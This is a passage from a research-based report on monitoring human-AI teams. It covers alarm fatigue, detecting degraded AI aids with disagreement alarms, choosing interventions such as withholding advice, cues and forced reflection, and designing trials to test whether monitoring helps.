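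Hospitals have measured alarm fatigue more than most workplaces. In adult intensive care, devices generate about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of alarms need no clinical intervention, according to research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on a general ward were nonactionable, meaning that they called for no treatment or consultation. The researchers then modelled how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms:

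| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The trend is less clear in the raw data. On the ward, the median response took 9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes in the three groups, so a typical response was no slower after 80 or more alarms. The slowest responses changed most. Nurses responded to three quarters of alarms within 17.8 minutes in the first group and within 57.6 minutes in the last. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, and a patient who sets off more alarms may have a busier nurse.

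*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect in three Swedish emergency departments, which recorded 396,011 alarms in two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and 128 extra alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the typical time was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. But confirming an alarm at the screen isn't the same as checking the patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard. Staff still described ignoring alarms in interviews, and one nurse compared them to the boy who cried wolf.

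Time on shift may matter as well. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a follow-up study by Bonafide and colleagues in which response time rose by 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift. If that compounds, responses take about 75% longer after four hours, when the fog reaches our analyst. The researchers also suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last couple of hours. If so, a quiet afternoon would do little to restore an analyst's attention after months of false alarms.

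The hospital evidence suggests that alarm fatigue is a serious risk for a team monitor, but we can't use it to predict how fast an analyst would tire of the alarms. The analyst would get far fewer false alarms than any of these nurses heard, since one every 230 images is about one per shift. The monitor should therefore record how often and how quickly people respond to its alarms, just as it records how they respond to the aid.

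### Finding out what changed

An alarm based on disagreement shows only that the analyst and the aid differ more than usual. Fog raises the disagreement rate to 44%, but the rate reaches 42% in clear weather with the tired analyst from the earlier example. That analyst is right on only 60% of images and should rely on the aid more rather than less.

Checking who was right in the disagreements can help to tell fog from fatigue. In fog, the analyst is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements (73%), but when tired, in only 6 of every 42 (14%). A colleague can judge five of the disputed images, without seeing either answer, in about twelve minutes. If the colleague is always right and agrees with the analyst on three of the five, the odds of fog rather than fatigue rise 13-fold. If the colleague is right only 80% of the time, the same result raises the odds just under threefold, so the unit's best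 reader should do the job.

Other checks are faster and need no colleague:

| What may have changed | Quick check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid | Rerun it on stored images | Its answers differ from last time |
| The analyst | A colleague judges recent disputed images | The colleague mostly sides with the aid |
| The sensor or weather | Compare contrast with earlier images, or photograph a known target | The pictures are worse |
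| The task | Check the orders and the share of "yes" answers | A new area, new kinds of vehicle, or more or fewer of them |

In the example, three results would together point to fog: the aid would give the same answers as before on the stored images, contrast would be low, and the colleague would mostly side with the analyst.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose a similar procedure for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other medical AI systems. They would use CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm would lead to a review of the system, the judge, the grading criteria and the mix of cases. Rescoring a fixed set of cases can show that the judge has changed but not whether it is reliable on current patients, so clinicians would also review new cases. The proposal is reasonable,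 but nobody has yet tested how well it works.

Some older evidence suggests that a monitor's sensor can work without correct answers. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) tracked changes in chest X-rays and in a model's output, and its measure correlated with methods that used the true diagnoses.

An alarm based on disagreement will miss some failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which a judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 medical notes, yet the judge misses all five unsafe ones. High agreement could also hide missed vehicles if fog obscured them from both the analyst and the aid. Both would answer "no", and disagreement might even fall. A unit therefore has to check a random sample of the images on which the two agree.

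### Moving baselines and new teams

Normal behaviour changes over time, so a monitor has to update its baseline, but the baseline can then absorb the degradation the monitor is supposed to detect. If the baseline is the disagreement rate over the last 100 images, it rises from 26% to 35% after 50 foggy images and to 44% after 100, when the monitor treats the foggy rate as normal. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports this failure in a version of CUSUM that kept updating its baseline after a change. The baseline drifted towards the new level and the cumulative sum stopped growing.

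Self-adjusting thresholds have the same weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), on networks of AI agents, proposes one to hold the long-run false-alarm rate at a chosen level. The printed formula seems to have a sign reversed, because it raises the threshold after every step *without* an alarm. Even with the sign corrected, the threshold would rise after real alarms as well as false ones, so a long degradation would push it up until alarms became rare again.

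Slow changes are especially easy to miss. If dust builds up on the camera lens and disagreement rises by one percentage point a week, a monitor that resets its baseline every month never measures a rise of more than about four points. If the monitor keeps its original baseline, the sum starts to drift upwards in the ninth week, when disagreement reaches 35%.

Keeping the original baseline forever doesn't work either. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. A monitor with a first-year baseline would have raised alarms constantly, while one with a moving baseline would have raised none. The researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had become complacent, and neither monitor would have shown which. Finding out would require checking the cases where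 the AI was wrong, because radiologists who had learned would still reject most of its false flags.

A unit should update a baseline only after testing the team on images with known answers and confirming that the team still meets its standard. Ten such images per shift give 200 in 20 shifts, which is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. That is fast enough to detect a problem like dust building up on a lens.

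A new team has no baseline. After 100 clear images, an observed disagreement rate of 26% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true rate could still be 35%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 300 images, or a shift and a half. Until then, the monitor can start with a baseline from other teams and gradually replace it with the new team's own data. For example, it could treat the usual 26% as if it came from 50 earlier images. If the new analyst then disagreed with the aid on 20 of the first 50 images, the estimate would be (13 + 20)/100 = 33%.

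Wang and Xie note that false alarms are harder to control when the baseline is uncertain. A new team therefore needs a higher threshold at first, and it can rely more on images with known answers, which need no baseline. New users also change quickly as they get to know a system, so the unit should measure the baseline again after a few weeks, even if no alarm has sounded.

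## Choosing an intervention and when to make it

After an alarm, someone has to decide how to respond. Adding a line of explanation does little harm if the alarm was false, but it may not be enough for an analyst who has stopped looking at the images. Removing the aid will certainly stop the analyst from copying its answers, but in clear weather it means ten fewer correct answers per hundred images. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they disrupt the work.

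| Intervention | How it works | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Show more or less of the AI's reasoning | Makes an answer easier to check, or quicker to read | Over-reliance when there is time to check; overload |
| Cue the person that trust is too high or too low | Prompts them to reconsider a habit | Reliance that hasn't caught up with a change in the AI |
| Require a judgement before the advice | Makes them form a view of their own | Accepting answers without looking |
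| Withhold the advice | Removes the answer they would copy | An AI that is now less accurate than the person |
| Message the team | Supplies a missing fact or corrects a plan | Conflicting plans, lost awareness |
| Move tasks | Gives work to whoever does it better or has time | Overload, or a member that can't do its part |
| Pause | Stops errors while someone looks for the cause | Errors that cost much more than delay |

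Moghaddam and Alipour group interventions into similar categories and add one in which the AI system asks a person for help. This suits a system that can detect when its output is uncertain, which the aid in fog cannot do.

### Showing more or less of the AI's reasoning

According to research that Moghaddam and Alipour review, explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking an answer much easier than doing the task. A box drawn around the supposed vehicle does this because the analyst can examine one spot instead of the whole image. The box can't help the analyst find missed vehicles, because the aid draws no box when it answers "no".

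Detail also takes time to read, so the right amount depends on how busy the person is. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that adjusts the amount of detail to a person's estimated trust and workload. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission and chose armour for each one. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but 23 in light armour if gunmen were inside, as they were half the time. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. At low transparency, it gave only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

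The controller is a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's trust and workload, each either low or high. It infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond. For each building it picks the transparency level with the highest expected value of

$$\zeta\,R_{\text{decision}}+(1-\zeta)\,R_{\text{time}}$$

Both rewards are penalties in seconds, and *ζ* sets how much good decisions count relative to fast ones. With *ζ* at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images because they took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when trust was very probably high, which is when people are most likely to follow a faulty recommendation.

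In two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants, the adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both speed and correctness. Showing the images every time gave the best decisions but slow responses. The controller therefore lets its designer choose a balance between speed and correctness, but it didn't beat fixed transparency on both together. A controller that showed the images for a random share of buildings would have been a useful comparison. It would also fall between the two constant settings, so we can't tell how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

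The trust estimate adds little to the record of behaviour. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time, so "trust" is almost another name for compliance. Compliance was also a poor strategy in this task. When the robot reported a building safe, gunmen were inside 30% of the time, so light armour took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's accuracy and had no other evidence should have chosen heavy armour even when the robot reported a building safe. Participants didn't know the robot's accuracy, and the thermal images probably helped by giving them evidence of their own.

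### Telling people that their trust is too high

A display can show that an AI has become unreliable without changing what people do. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone look. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed the fall throughout. Participants who had only the gauge inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance.

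Other participants also received a cue when their behaviour suggested over-trust, which Okamura and Yamada define as

$$P_{\text{trust}}>\hat P_{\text{man}}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{man}}>P_{\text{auto}}$$

The left-hand condition is that the person rates the automation's chance of success above their own, which the software inferred from their choice of automatic inspection. The right-hand condition is that the person is in fact more accurate than the automation. The cue appeared when both conditions held at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

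| Cue | Manual checks in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 72% |

Only the written message produced significantly more manual checks than giving no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest it worked because it mentioned the choice the person was making, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

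The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the cue. In the storm, manual checks were right 86–90% of the time and automatic checks about half the time, so raising the share of manual checks from 22% to 63% should improve accuracy by about 15 points. The observed difference was 12 points, based on only six checkpoints per person. The message significantly improved a related measure, the ability to tell potholes from sound road. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time.

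The experiment also ended before the weather improved, so we can't tell whether participants learned when to trust the drone or simply obeyed a message that appeared whenever they pressed "Auto". People who had learned would have returned to automatic inspection once the sky cleared. The experiment did not test a cue for under-trust, such as a message to an analyst who overrides a reliable aid.

For the detection aid, the right-hand condition is hard to assess. Okamura and Yamada knew when manual inspection was better because they controlled the weather. A real monitor has to estimate this, and if the estimate is wrong, its cues will steer people away from good advice. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) criticises the trigger because it only counts how often a person wrongly hands over a task or keeps it. The trigger ignores which cues the person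 has already had and which failures they have seen, although an analyst who has just seen the aid miss a lorry in fog may not need a cue. The paper proposes training a model on the history of the collaboration to predict whether the person will rely on the AI, then using that prediction to decide whether to give a cue.

### Requiring a judgement before the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them with ordinary explanations. In the first, participants decided on their own and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis included 199 participants, whose task was to replace one ingredient in each meal to lower its carbohydrate content. The simulated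 AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation only | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no good reason here to prefer a 30-second wait to a click.

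In the bottom row of the table, forced reflection raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong, yet overall accuracy hardly moved. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% where it was right. If so, forced reflection improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because small errors in the averages would shift it, and analysts may not respond as these online participants did. But it suggests requiring a first judgement in fog, when the aid is wrong 40% of the time, and mostly leaving the analyst alone in clear weather, when it is wrong 10% of the time.

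Medical research gives another reason for restraint. Moghaddam and Alipour report that, across 52 clinical studies, teams did better when clinicians saw the AI's advice along with the case than when they saw it afterwards. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from seeing it afterwards. They may have held on to their first decision, which would protect them from wrong advice but also keep them from using right advice.

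The meal experiment gave only weak evidence that people dislike forced reflection, although this is often claimed and Moghaddam and Alipour also say that users prefer it less. Participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with forced reflection and 3.78 with ordinary explanations, a difference that was not significant. They did find the forced versions significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). User preference would be a poor basis for choosing a design anyway, because the participants who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

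Later work tries to fit the help to the person and the moment. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a system that learns from past decisions what kind of assistance to give each person and when, aiming for either accuracy or the person's own learning. They credit such support with better joint results "in places". An organisation would have to choose between accuracy and learning, because giving an analyst less help may improve their accuracy today or only next month.

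### Withholding the advice

With the aid, the analyst who gives in to most of its errors gets 90% of clear images right and 67% of foggy ones. Alone, the analyst gets 80% in any weather. Hiding the aid's answers therefore gains 13 points in fog and loses 10 in clear weather. If *b* is the probability of fog, hiding them pays when

$$13\,b>10\,(1-b),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad b>\frac{10}{23}\approx 43\%$$

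This is higher than the 33% threshold from the first example because that analyst followed the aid every time and had more to gain. Analysts who discriminate better need a higher threshold still:

| Right answers kept against the aid's errors | With the aid, clear | With the aid, fog | Hide the aid when the chance of fog exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| A quarter | 90% | 67% | 43% |
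| Half | 90% | 73% | 60% |
| All | 90% | 87% | Never |

A unit that hid the aid from everyone whenever fog seemed likely would make its best analyst worse.

If only 27% of alarms are right, as in the earlier example of rare degradation, hiding the aid after every alarm changes the average result by 0.27 × 13 − 0.73 × 10 = −3.8 correct answers per hundred images. Ignoring the alarm would be better, and checking it would be better still. Suppose the independent second check is a comparison of image contrast, with the same 90% and 5% rates as the alarm. Hiding the aid only when this check is also positive gains an average of 0.243 × 13 − 0.037 × 10 = 2.8 correct answers per hundred images. If the conditions are likely to last for a hundred images, the check is worth making even if it takes the analyst away from two of them.

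The check is even more important because the tired analyst described earlier triggers the same alarm, and hiding the aid would lower that person's performance by 28 points.

A single threshold would also make the aid flicker on and off. At a 43% belief in fog, one disagreement raises the belief to 56% and one agreement lowers it to 36%. The usual remedy is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for switching something on and off. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend it, with minimum waiting times, for the distance that mobile robots keep from workers. The monitor might hide the aid when the belief rises above 55% and bring it back when the belief falls below 30%, which would take at least four agreements in a row. The monitor can still count agreements while the aid is hidden, as long as the software keeps running in the background.

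Occasionally withholding advice may help analysts keep their expertise in the longer term. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person worth consulting. An hour without the aid would let analysts practise, and the unit could schedule it for a clear day with little at stake.

### Messages to the team

When team members have conflicting plans or lack a fact, someone has to send a message, because changing how one person sees the AI's advice won't help. The largest set of such messages comes from the third study of the ASIST programme, which used another *Minecraft* rescue task. One of six AI advisers watched each three-person team and sent it text messages. Bendell, Williams and colleagues counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, about nine per mission (*Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative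 Environments*, 2023).

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages by content. They then compared the share of each kind with how well teams did in their second mission:

| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A nearby victim is ready to move | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes remain | 6.5% | 0.25 |
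| Encouragement | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

In one mission, an adviser sent that encouragement 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 copies of "Great job adapting your behavior!"

Williams and colleagues write that information improved results and encouragement harmed them. The data can't establish either claim, because advisers chose the messages in response to what teams did rather than at random. A team's performance could therefore have influenced its messages as easily as the reverse. For example, an adviser can tell a team that five stabilised victims need transport only after the team has stabilised five victims. Advisers may likewise have sent encouragement because a team was struggling.

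Such correlations can be misleading. Bendell and colleagues found that, among one adviser's teams, those that received a larger share of messages about the game's markers placed fewer of them (r = −0.60). Bendell and colleagues say the messages reduced the use of markers, but it seems more likely that the adviser reminded the teams that weren't using them.

Differences between the advisers are another possible explanation. Some of the six sent a lot of encouragement and others none, and they also differed in what else they said and when. The combined data may therefore show only that the more encouraging advisers were worse in other ways or had weaker teams. Analysing each adviser separately avoids this problem but leaves very little data. One adviser's encouragement had a correlation of −0.56 with score, but the reported significance level implies only about 14 teams. Bendell and colleagues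 tested many such correlations and warn that some of their findings may be false positives.

The three correlations are also not independent, because a larger share of encouragement leaves a smaller share for everything else. Teams that received more encouragement also received more messages altogether (r = 0.91), so the interruptions could have done the harm regardless of the messages' content. Only about 67 messages, 3.2% of the total, were information messages, fewer than one for every three missions.

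Sending the same line 38 times still isn't sensible. A limit on repeats would be easy to add, and a rule like Socratic's, which sends a message only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption, would probably have blocked most of them. The correlations are a good reason to test factual messages against encouragement by randomly assigning teams to receive one or the other.

Software that moderates group discussion usually relies on even simpler triggers. Moghaddam and Alipour found that it keeps time, prompts quiet members or summarises, mostly in response to counts of messages or minutes of talk. Of the 12 group studies in their review, five built a detailed model of the group's state and eight intervened at group level, but only two did both. One of these supports a human moderator according to the stage of the discussion. In the other, an AI mediator drafts statements of the group's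 common ground and revises them over several rounds. Software has therefore hardly ever used the measures of team coordination described earlier to time its interventions in a group. A rule to prompt anyone who has talked for less than a tenth of the time is easy to check, but it would interrupt a drone pilot who is quiet because flying low in fog takes all of their attention.

### Could an AI moderator change a team's norms?

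A moderator that speaks to a crew all day may affect how its members treat each other, including whether they feel free to disagree. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility with 905 people, who talked by text for ten minutes in groups of three. They didn't know that one or two of the others might be AI. Each AI member was either supportive, with an encouraging tone, or contrarian, often questioning and disagreeing. The groups ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story.

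Participants labelled 31% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI, so they could barely tell the difference. In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without penalty, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and lowered the rated quality of the discussion by 0.86. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no clear effect on psychological safety. Yet people who had talked with one contrarian AI and another person improved their own answers on the survival ranking by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

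This is good evidence that an AI's manner can affect a group within minutes, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. But the raters scored the chat transcripts, so part of the effect on quality may come from the AI's own messages, which could have raised or lowered the scores even if the people behaved no differently.

These findings about hidden teammates apply less directly to an announced moderator. A crew would know that its moderator was software, and might discount its tone or find it annoying. The effects remained when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well people could identify the AI, but they told nobody about it in advance, so the study didn't test disclosure. A moderator also speaks less than a full member does, though it may carry more authority if command installed it. It's plausible that an AI moderator would change a crew's norms unnoticed, but the study doesn't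 show this.

There is reason to treat the moderator's tone as a setting that somebody chooses and reviews. A unit could restrict the moderator to facts and questions, then check whether junior members still challenge others as often as before. If an analyst and a drone pilot are arguing about which road the camera shows, sending them the drone's coordinates would be more useful than encouraging or challenging either of them.

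### Moving tasks and pausing

Reassigning work is useful when a team member is overloaded or can no longer do its part. In clear weather, the aid alone is right on 90% of images, as often as the analyst and the aid together, so an overloaded analyst could pass it some images with no loss of accuracy. In fog, the same transfer would lower accuracy on those images from 80%, which the analyst achieves alone, to 60%. The queue may be growing because foggy images take longer, so the monitor has to identify the cause before reassigning images to the aid.

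People may not be the best judges of which tasks to hand over. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI systems delegated well and people did not, because people misjudged what they knew. This supports having the monitor propose how to divide the tasks and the analyst approve it. But frequent reassignment also causes failures, because whoever takes over a task needs time to understand the situation.

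Pausing stops both the errors and the useful work. An analyst working alone in fog gets 20 images right and 5 wrong in an hour, so pausing for that hour is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. An analyst who copies the aid in fog gets 15 right and 10 wrong, which lowers the threshold to 1.5 times, but hiding the aid would usually be better than pausing. Pausing makes more sense if the images can wait until the fog lifts, or if the next step can't be undone, such as sending a patrol to the wrong village.

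Pausing one member of the team is often enough. In Moghaddam and Alipour's example of a factory floor, a robot near a queue holds its position while the people keep working. The unit could similarly stop an AI agent from filing reports while the analyst continues. Anything that is paused must be in a safe state first. An image can stay on the screen for an hour, but a drone flying low along a road in fog has to climb before anyone can take time to think.

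## Testing whether monitoring helps

A monitor can make a team perform worse even when its alarm and its response each seem sensible. For example, if most alarms are false, hiding the aid after every alarm makes the analyst less accurate. The unit therefore has to test the whole monitor, from the data it collects to the messages it sends. It makes sense to start with tests that can't harm anyone.

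### Five tests, from recordings to real shifts

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the monitor runs on recordings of past teams | When it would have raised alarms, and how many would have been false | What the team would have done next |
| Simulated teams | Whether the rules work as designed, over thousands of runs and rare failures | How people respond |
| People in a simulator | Whether the messages change what people do and how well they do it | Whether the effect lasts through months of real work |
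| Silent trial: the monitor runs on live work but shows its alarms to no operator | False alarms and data faults in real conditions | Whether the messages help |
| Limited use: a few crews, a few kinds of message | The effect on real work | Rare failures and slow changes in habits |

In a replay, the recorded behaviour doesn't change when the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the alarm comes 27 images into the fog, and the recorded analyst keeps copying the aid. If the log includes first judgements, the designers can calculate that an analyst working alone from then on would have got about 9.5 more of the remaining 73 images right. This assumes the analyst obeys the alarm immediately, but a real analyst might ignore it. The designers can't make even this calculation for a message that changes a crew's route, because everything afterwards depends on how the crew responds.

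*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses replay to test when an AI system should join a group chat, and finds that models tend to speak too early. One of its measures is the span from the earliest to the latest turn at which participants considered it acceptable for the AI to join. Speaking within that span shows that a model's timing seems reasonable to people, but not that its contribution would have improved the conversation.

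Simulated teams respond to interventions only in the ways their designers assume. For example, the prompts timed by ANCHOR worked much better with one model of the team than with another. Designers should therefore test with several kinds of simulated people, including some who ignore messages and some who overreact to them.

A simulator with real participants is the first place to measure people's responses, and researchers can stage failures there safely. But the National Academies committee warns that a testbed without real-world uncertainty leaves out a critical element. The committee cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only in the field.

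A silent trial measures false alarms much faster than it measures detection. If 20 clear shifts pass without a false alarm, the true rate is probably below 14% of shifts. But if fog comes on one shift in 20, that month of work will include only about one chance to detect it. The unit also has to decide beforehand who may warn the team during the trial, because it would be wrong to let a patrol set out on bad advice to protect the data.

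During a limited deployment, the monitor should start with messages that people can ignore, and only later hide the aid or reassign tasks. Randomly assigning whole crews to the monitor is safer than switching it on for random shifts, because a crew may carry habits from one shift to the next.

### What to compare the monitor with

A team may do better after getting a monitor because it has had more practice, because any interruption would help, or because the monitor gave it information that would have been just as useful at another time. Separating these explanations takes three comparison groups. The results below are invented.

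| Group | Accuracy in fog | What a lead over this group rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, but the same recording | 67% | Practice, or extra care because someone is recording |
| The same number of messages at random times | 69% | Any interruption helps |
| The same information on a permanent display | 74% | The information is enough without the timing |
| Monitor | 76% | – |

A trial with only the first comparison would appear to show that the monitor adds nine points, although a display would provide seven of them. The display might not do as well in practice. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a permanent gauge hardly changed behaviour, but a written message at the right moment did.

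Messages sent at random times can also do harm, for example by telling a pilot to take a road the drone has just left. The group with the monitor would then do better than the random group partly because the random messages were bad. Researchers should use only messages that are true when they arrive and check whether the random group does worse than the group with no monitor.

*A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) shows how to test whether the timing of an intervention matters. Prinzel randomly assigned 36 people to three groups, and all of them did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the first group, each person's own brain activity triggered the switches. Each person in the second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, and the third group got random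 sequences. The first group made smaller tracking errors and reported less workload than either of the others, so switching alone can't explain the benefit. This is good evidence that timing mattered in that task, but the groups were small and the participants weren't working in teams.

Random assignment also avoids the problem in ASIST's third study, where advisers chose their messages based on how teams were doing. The groups should have similar mixes of easy and hard cases and of new and experienced operators. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for interventions on reliance, and noted that studies often don't relate their reliance measures to task difficulty or expertise.

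### Teams the monitor hasn't seen

A model can do well on a test by recognising the team instead of detecting the problem. Suppose 20 analysts each contribute 100 images, and ten of the analysts habitually over-rely on the aid. If the designers train on a random half of the images and test on the other half, the same people appear in both. A model that recognised each analyst's clicking speed could label every test image correctly without learning anything about over-reliance, but it would do no better than chance on a new analyst.

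The designers should therefore put all of a team's data in either training or testing. They also have to choose the alarm threshold without looking at the test teams, or it will fit those teams better than it would fit new ones. A monitor that learns from each analyst's first shifts may also use those shifts in the test, provided that it would have them in real use and is scored only on later shifts.

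Testing on new teams isn't enough if all the recordings come from one place and one version of the aid. The National Academies committee gives the example of a military system that looks for targets in a new region after training on older images from elsewhere. A test for such a system should hold back all the recordings from one region, and preferably those from a later software version.

### A planned drop in the AI's accuracy

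Researchers can test a monitor faster by deliberately lowering the AI's accuracy than by waiting for the AI to fail. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a standard form of this test. The paper relies entirely on a reanalysis of five earlier studies, in which a total of 1,074 participants made decisions individually.

The clearest case is a chess study with 100 participants and 30 trials. In one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. The share of good final moves was 0.696 in trials 11–20, 0.208 in trials 21–25 and 0.328 in trials 26–30. Liu divides performance in each later window, *qₖ*, by performance before the drop, *q*₀, and averages the losses over the *K* windows:

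$$p_k=\frac{q_k}{q_0},\qquad FR=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,1-p_k)$$

Functional resilience (*FR*) is 1 if no performance is lost and 0 if all of it is. In the chess study, performance in the two windows was 0.208/0.696 = 0.299 and 0.328/0.696 = 0.471 of its earlier level. The losses were therefore 0.701 and 0.529, which average 0.615, so *FR* is 1 − 0.615 = 0.385, with a 95% interval of 0.322 to 0.455. Because the formula averages over time, a brief drop lowers *FR* less than a long one of the same depth.

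Participants' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable change, so harder positions probably don't explain the fall. The score of 0.208 is also close to what people would get by accepting every suggestion from an AI that was right 20% of the time. Some participants adapted, but of the 48 whose starting performance was high enough to analyse individually, only four got back to 90% of that level in the last five trials.

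Ten trials are too few to tell where recovery would have levelled off. The main statistical comparison was with a group whose AI improved from 20% to 80%, so it combines one group's loss with the other's gain. A third group with a steady AI would have been a better control. *FR* also depends on the choice of baseline, and using all of the first 20 trials raises it to 0.443.

A score of 1 may also be impossible, because the baseline includes good advice that is no longer available. Our analyst scores 90% with the aid in clear weather and 80% alone. If the analyst stopped using the aid the moment it failed, *FR* would be 80/90, or 0.89.

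Many studies contain occasional wrong advice instead of a lasting drop. For these, Liu compares accuracy before and after the advice on only those cases where the AI was wrong:

| Study | People | Right before wrong advice | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The dermatology participants were professionals and lost less than the novices judging art, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to expertise. In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). A monitor that discourages all use of the AI could therefore look excellent if tested only on wrong advice.

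In trip planning, final accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, but most of that variation was already present in the first judgements. A researcher who recorded only final answers might have attributed this variation to the AI. The fifth study, with 249 people, tested a tutorial on logical reasoning. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. However, accuracy after wrong advice hardly changed (−1.4 points, interval −8.9 to 6.0). Better self-assessment is therefore not enough to show that a monitor protects the accuracy of the work.

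To test the analyst's monitor this way, researchers could use 200 equally clear images and alter the aid's answers so that 90% are right in the first hundred and 60% in the second. Because the images are equally clear, any fall in the score comes from the advice. With no monitor, the analyst's accuracy drops to 67%, and *FR* is 67/90 = 0.74. If the monitor raises its alarm 27 images into the second hundred and the analyst then works alone, *FR* over the four windows of 25 images is about 0.85. This is most of the possible gain from 0.74 to 0.89.

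Other analysts should take the same test with an aid that stays at 90%, to measure the harm from false alarms. At that threshold, having analysts work alone for an hour after each false alarm reduces right answers by about one per hundred images. A third version, in which the aid recovers, would show whether analysts start using it again. Researchers should vary when the drop comes, or participants will learn to expect it.

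Liu suggests that the same method could measure a team's joint output, especially when one AI gives every member the same wrong advice, but presents no data from teams. In 2022, the National Academies committee considered measures of team resilience to be at an early stage.

### How many teams a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement is real. The standard formula for the number of teams in each group is

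$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.5^2}\approx 63$$

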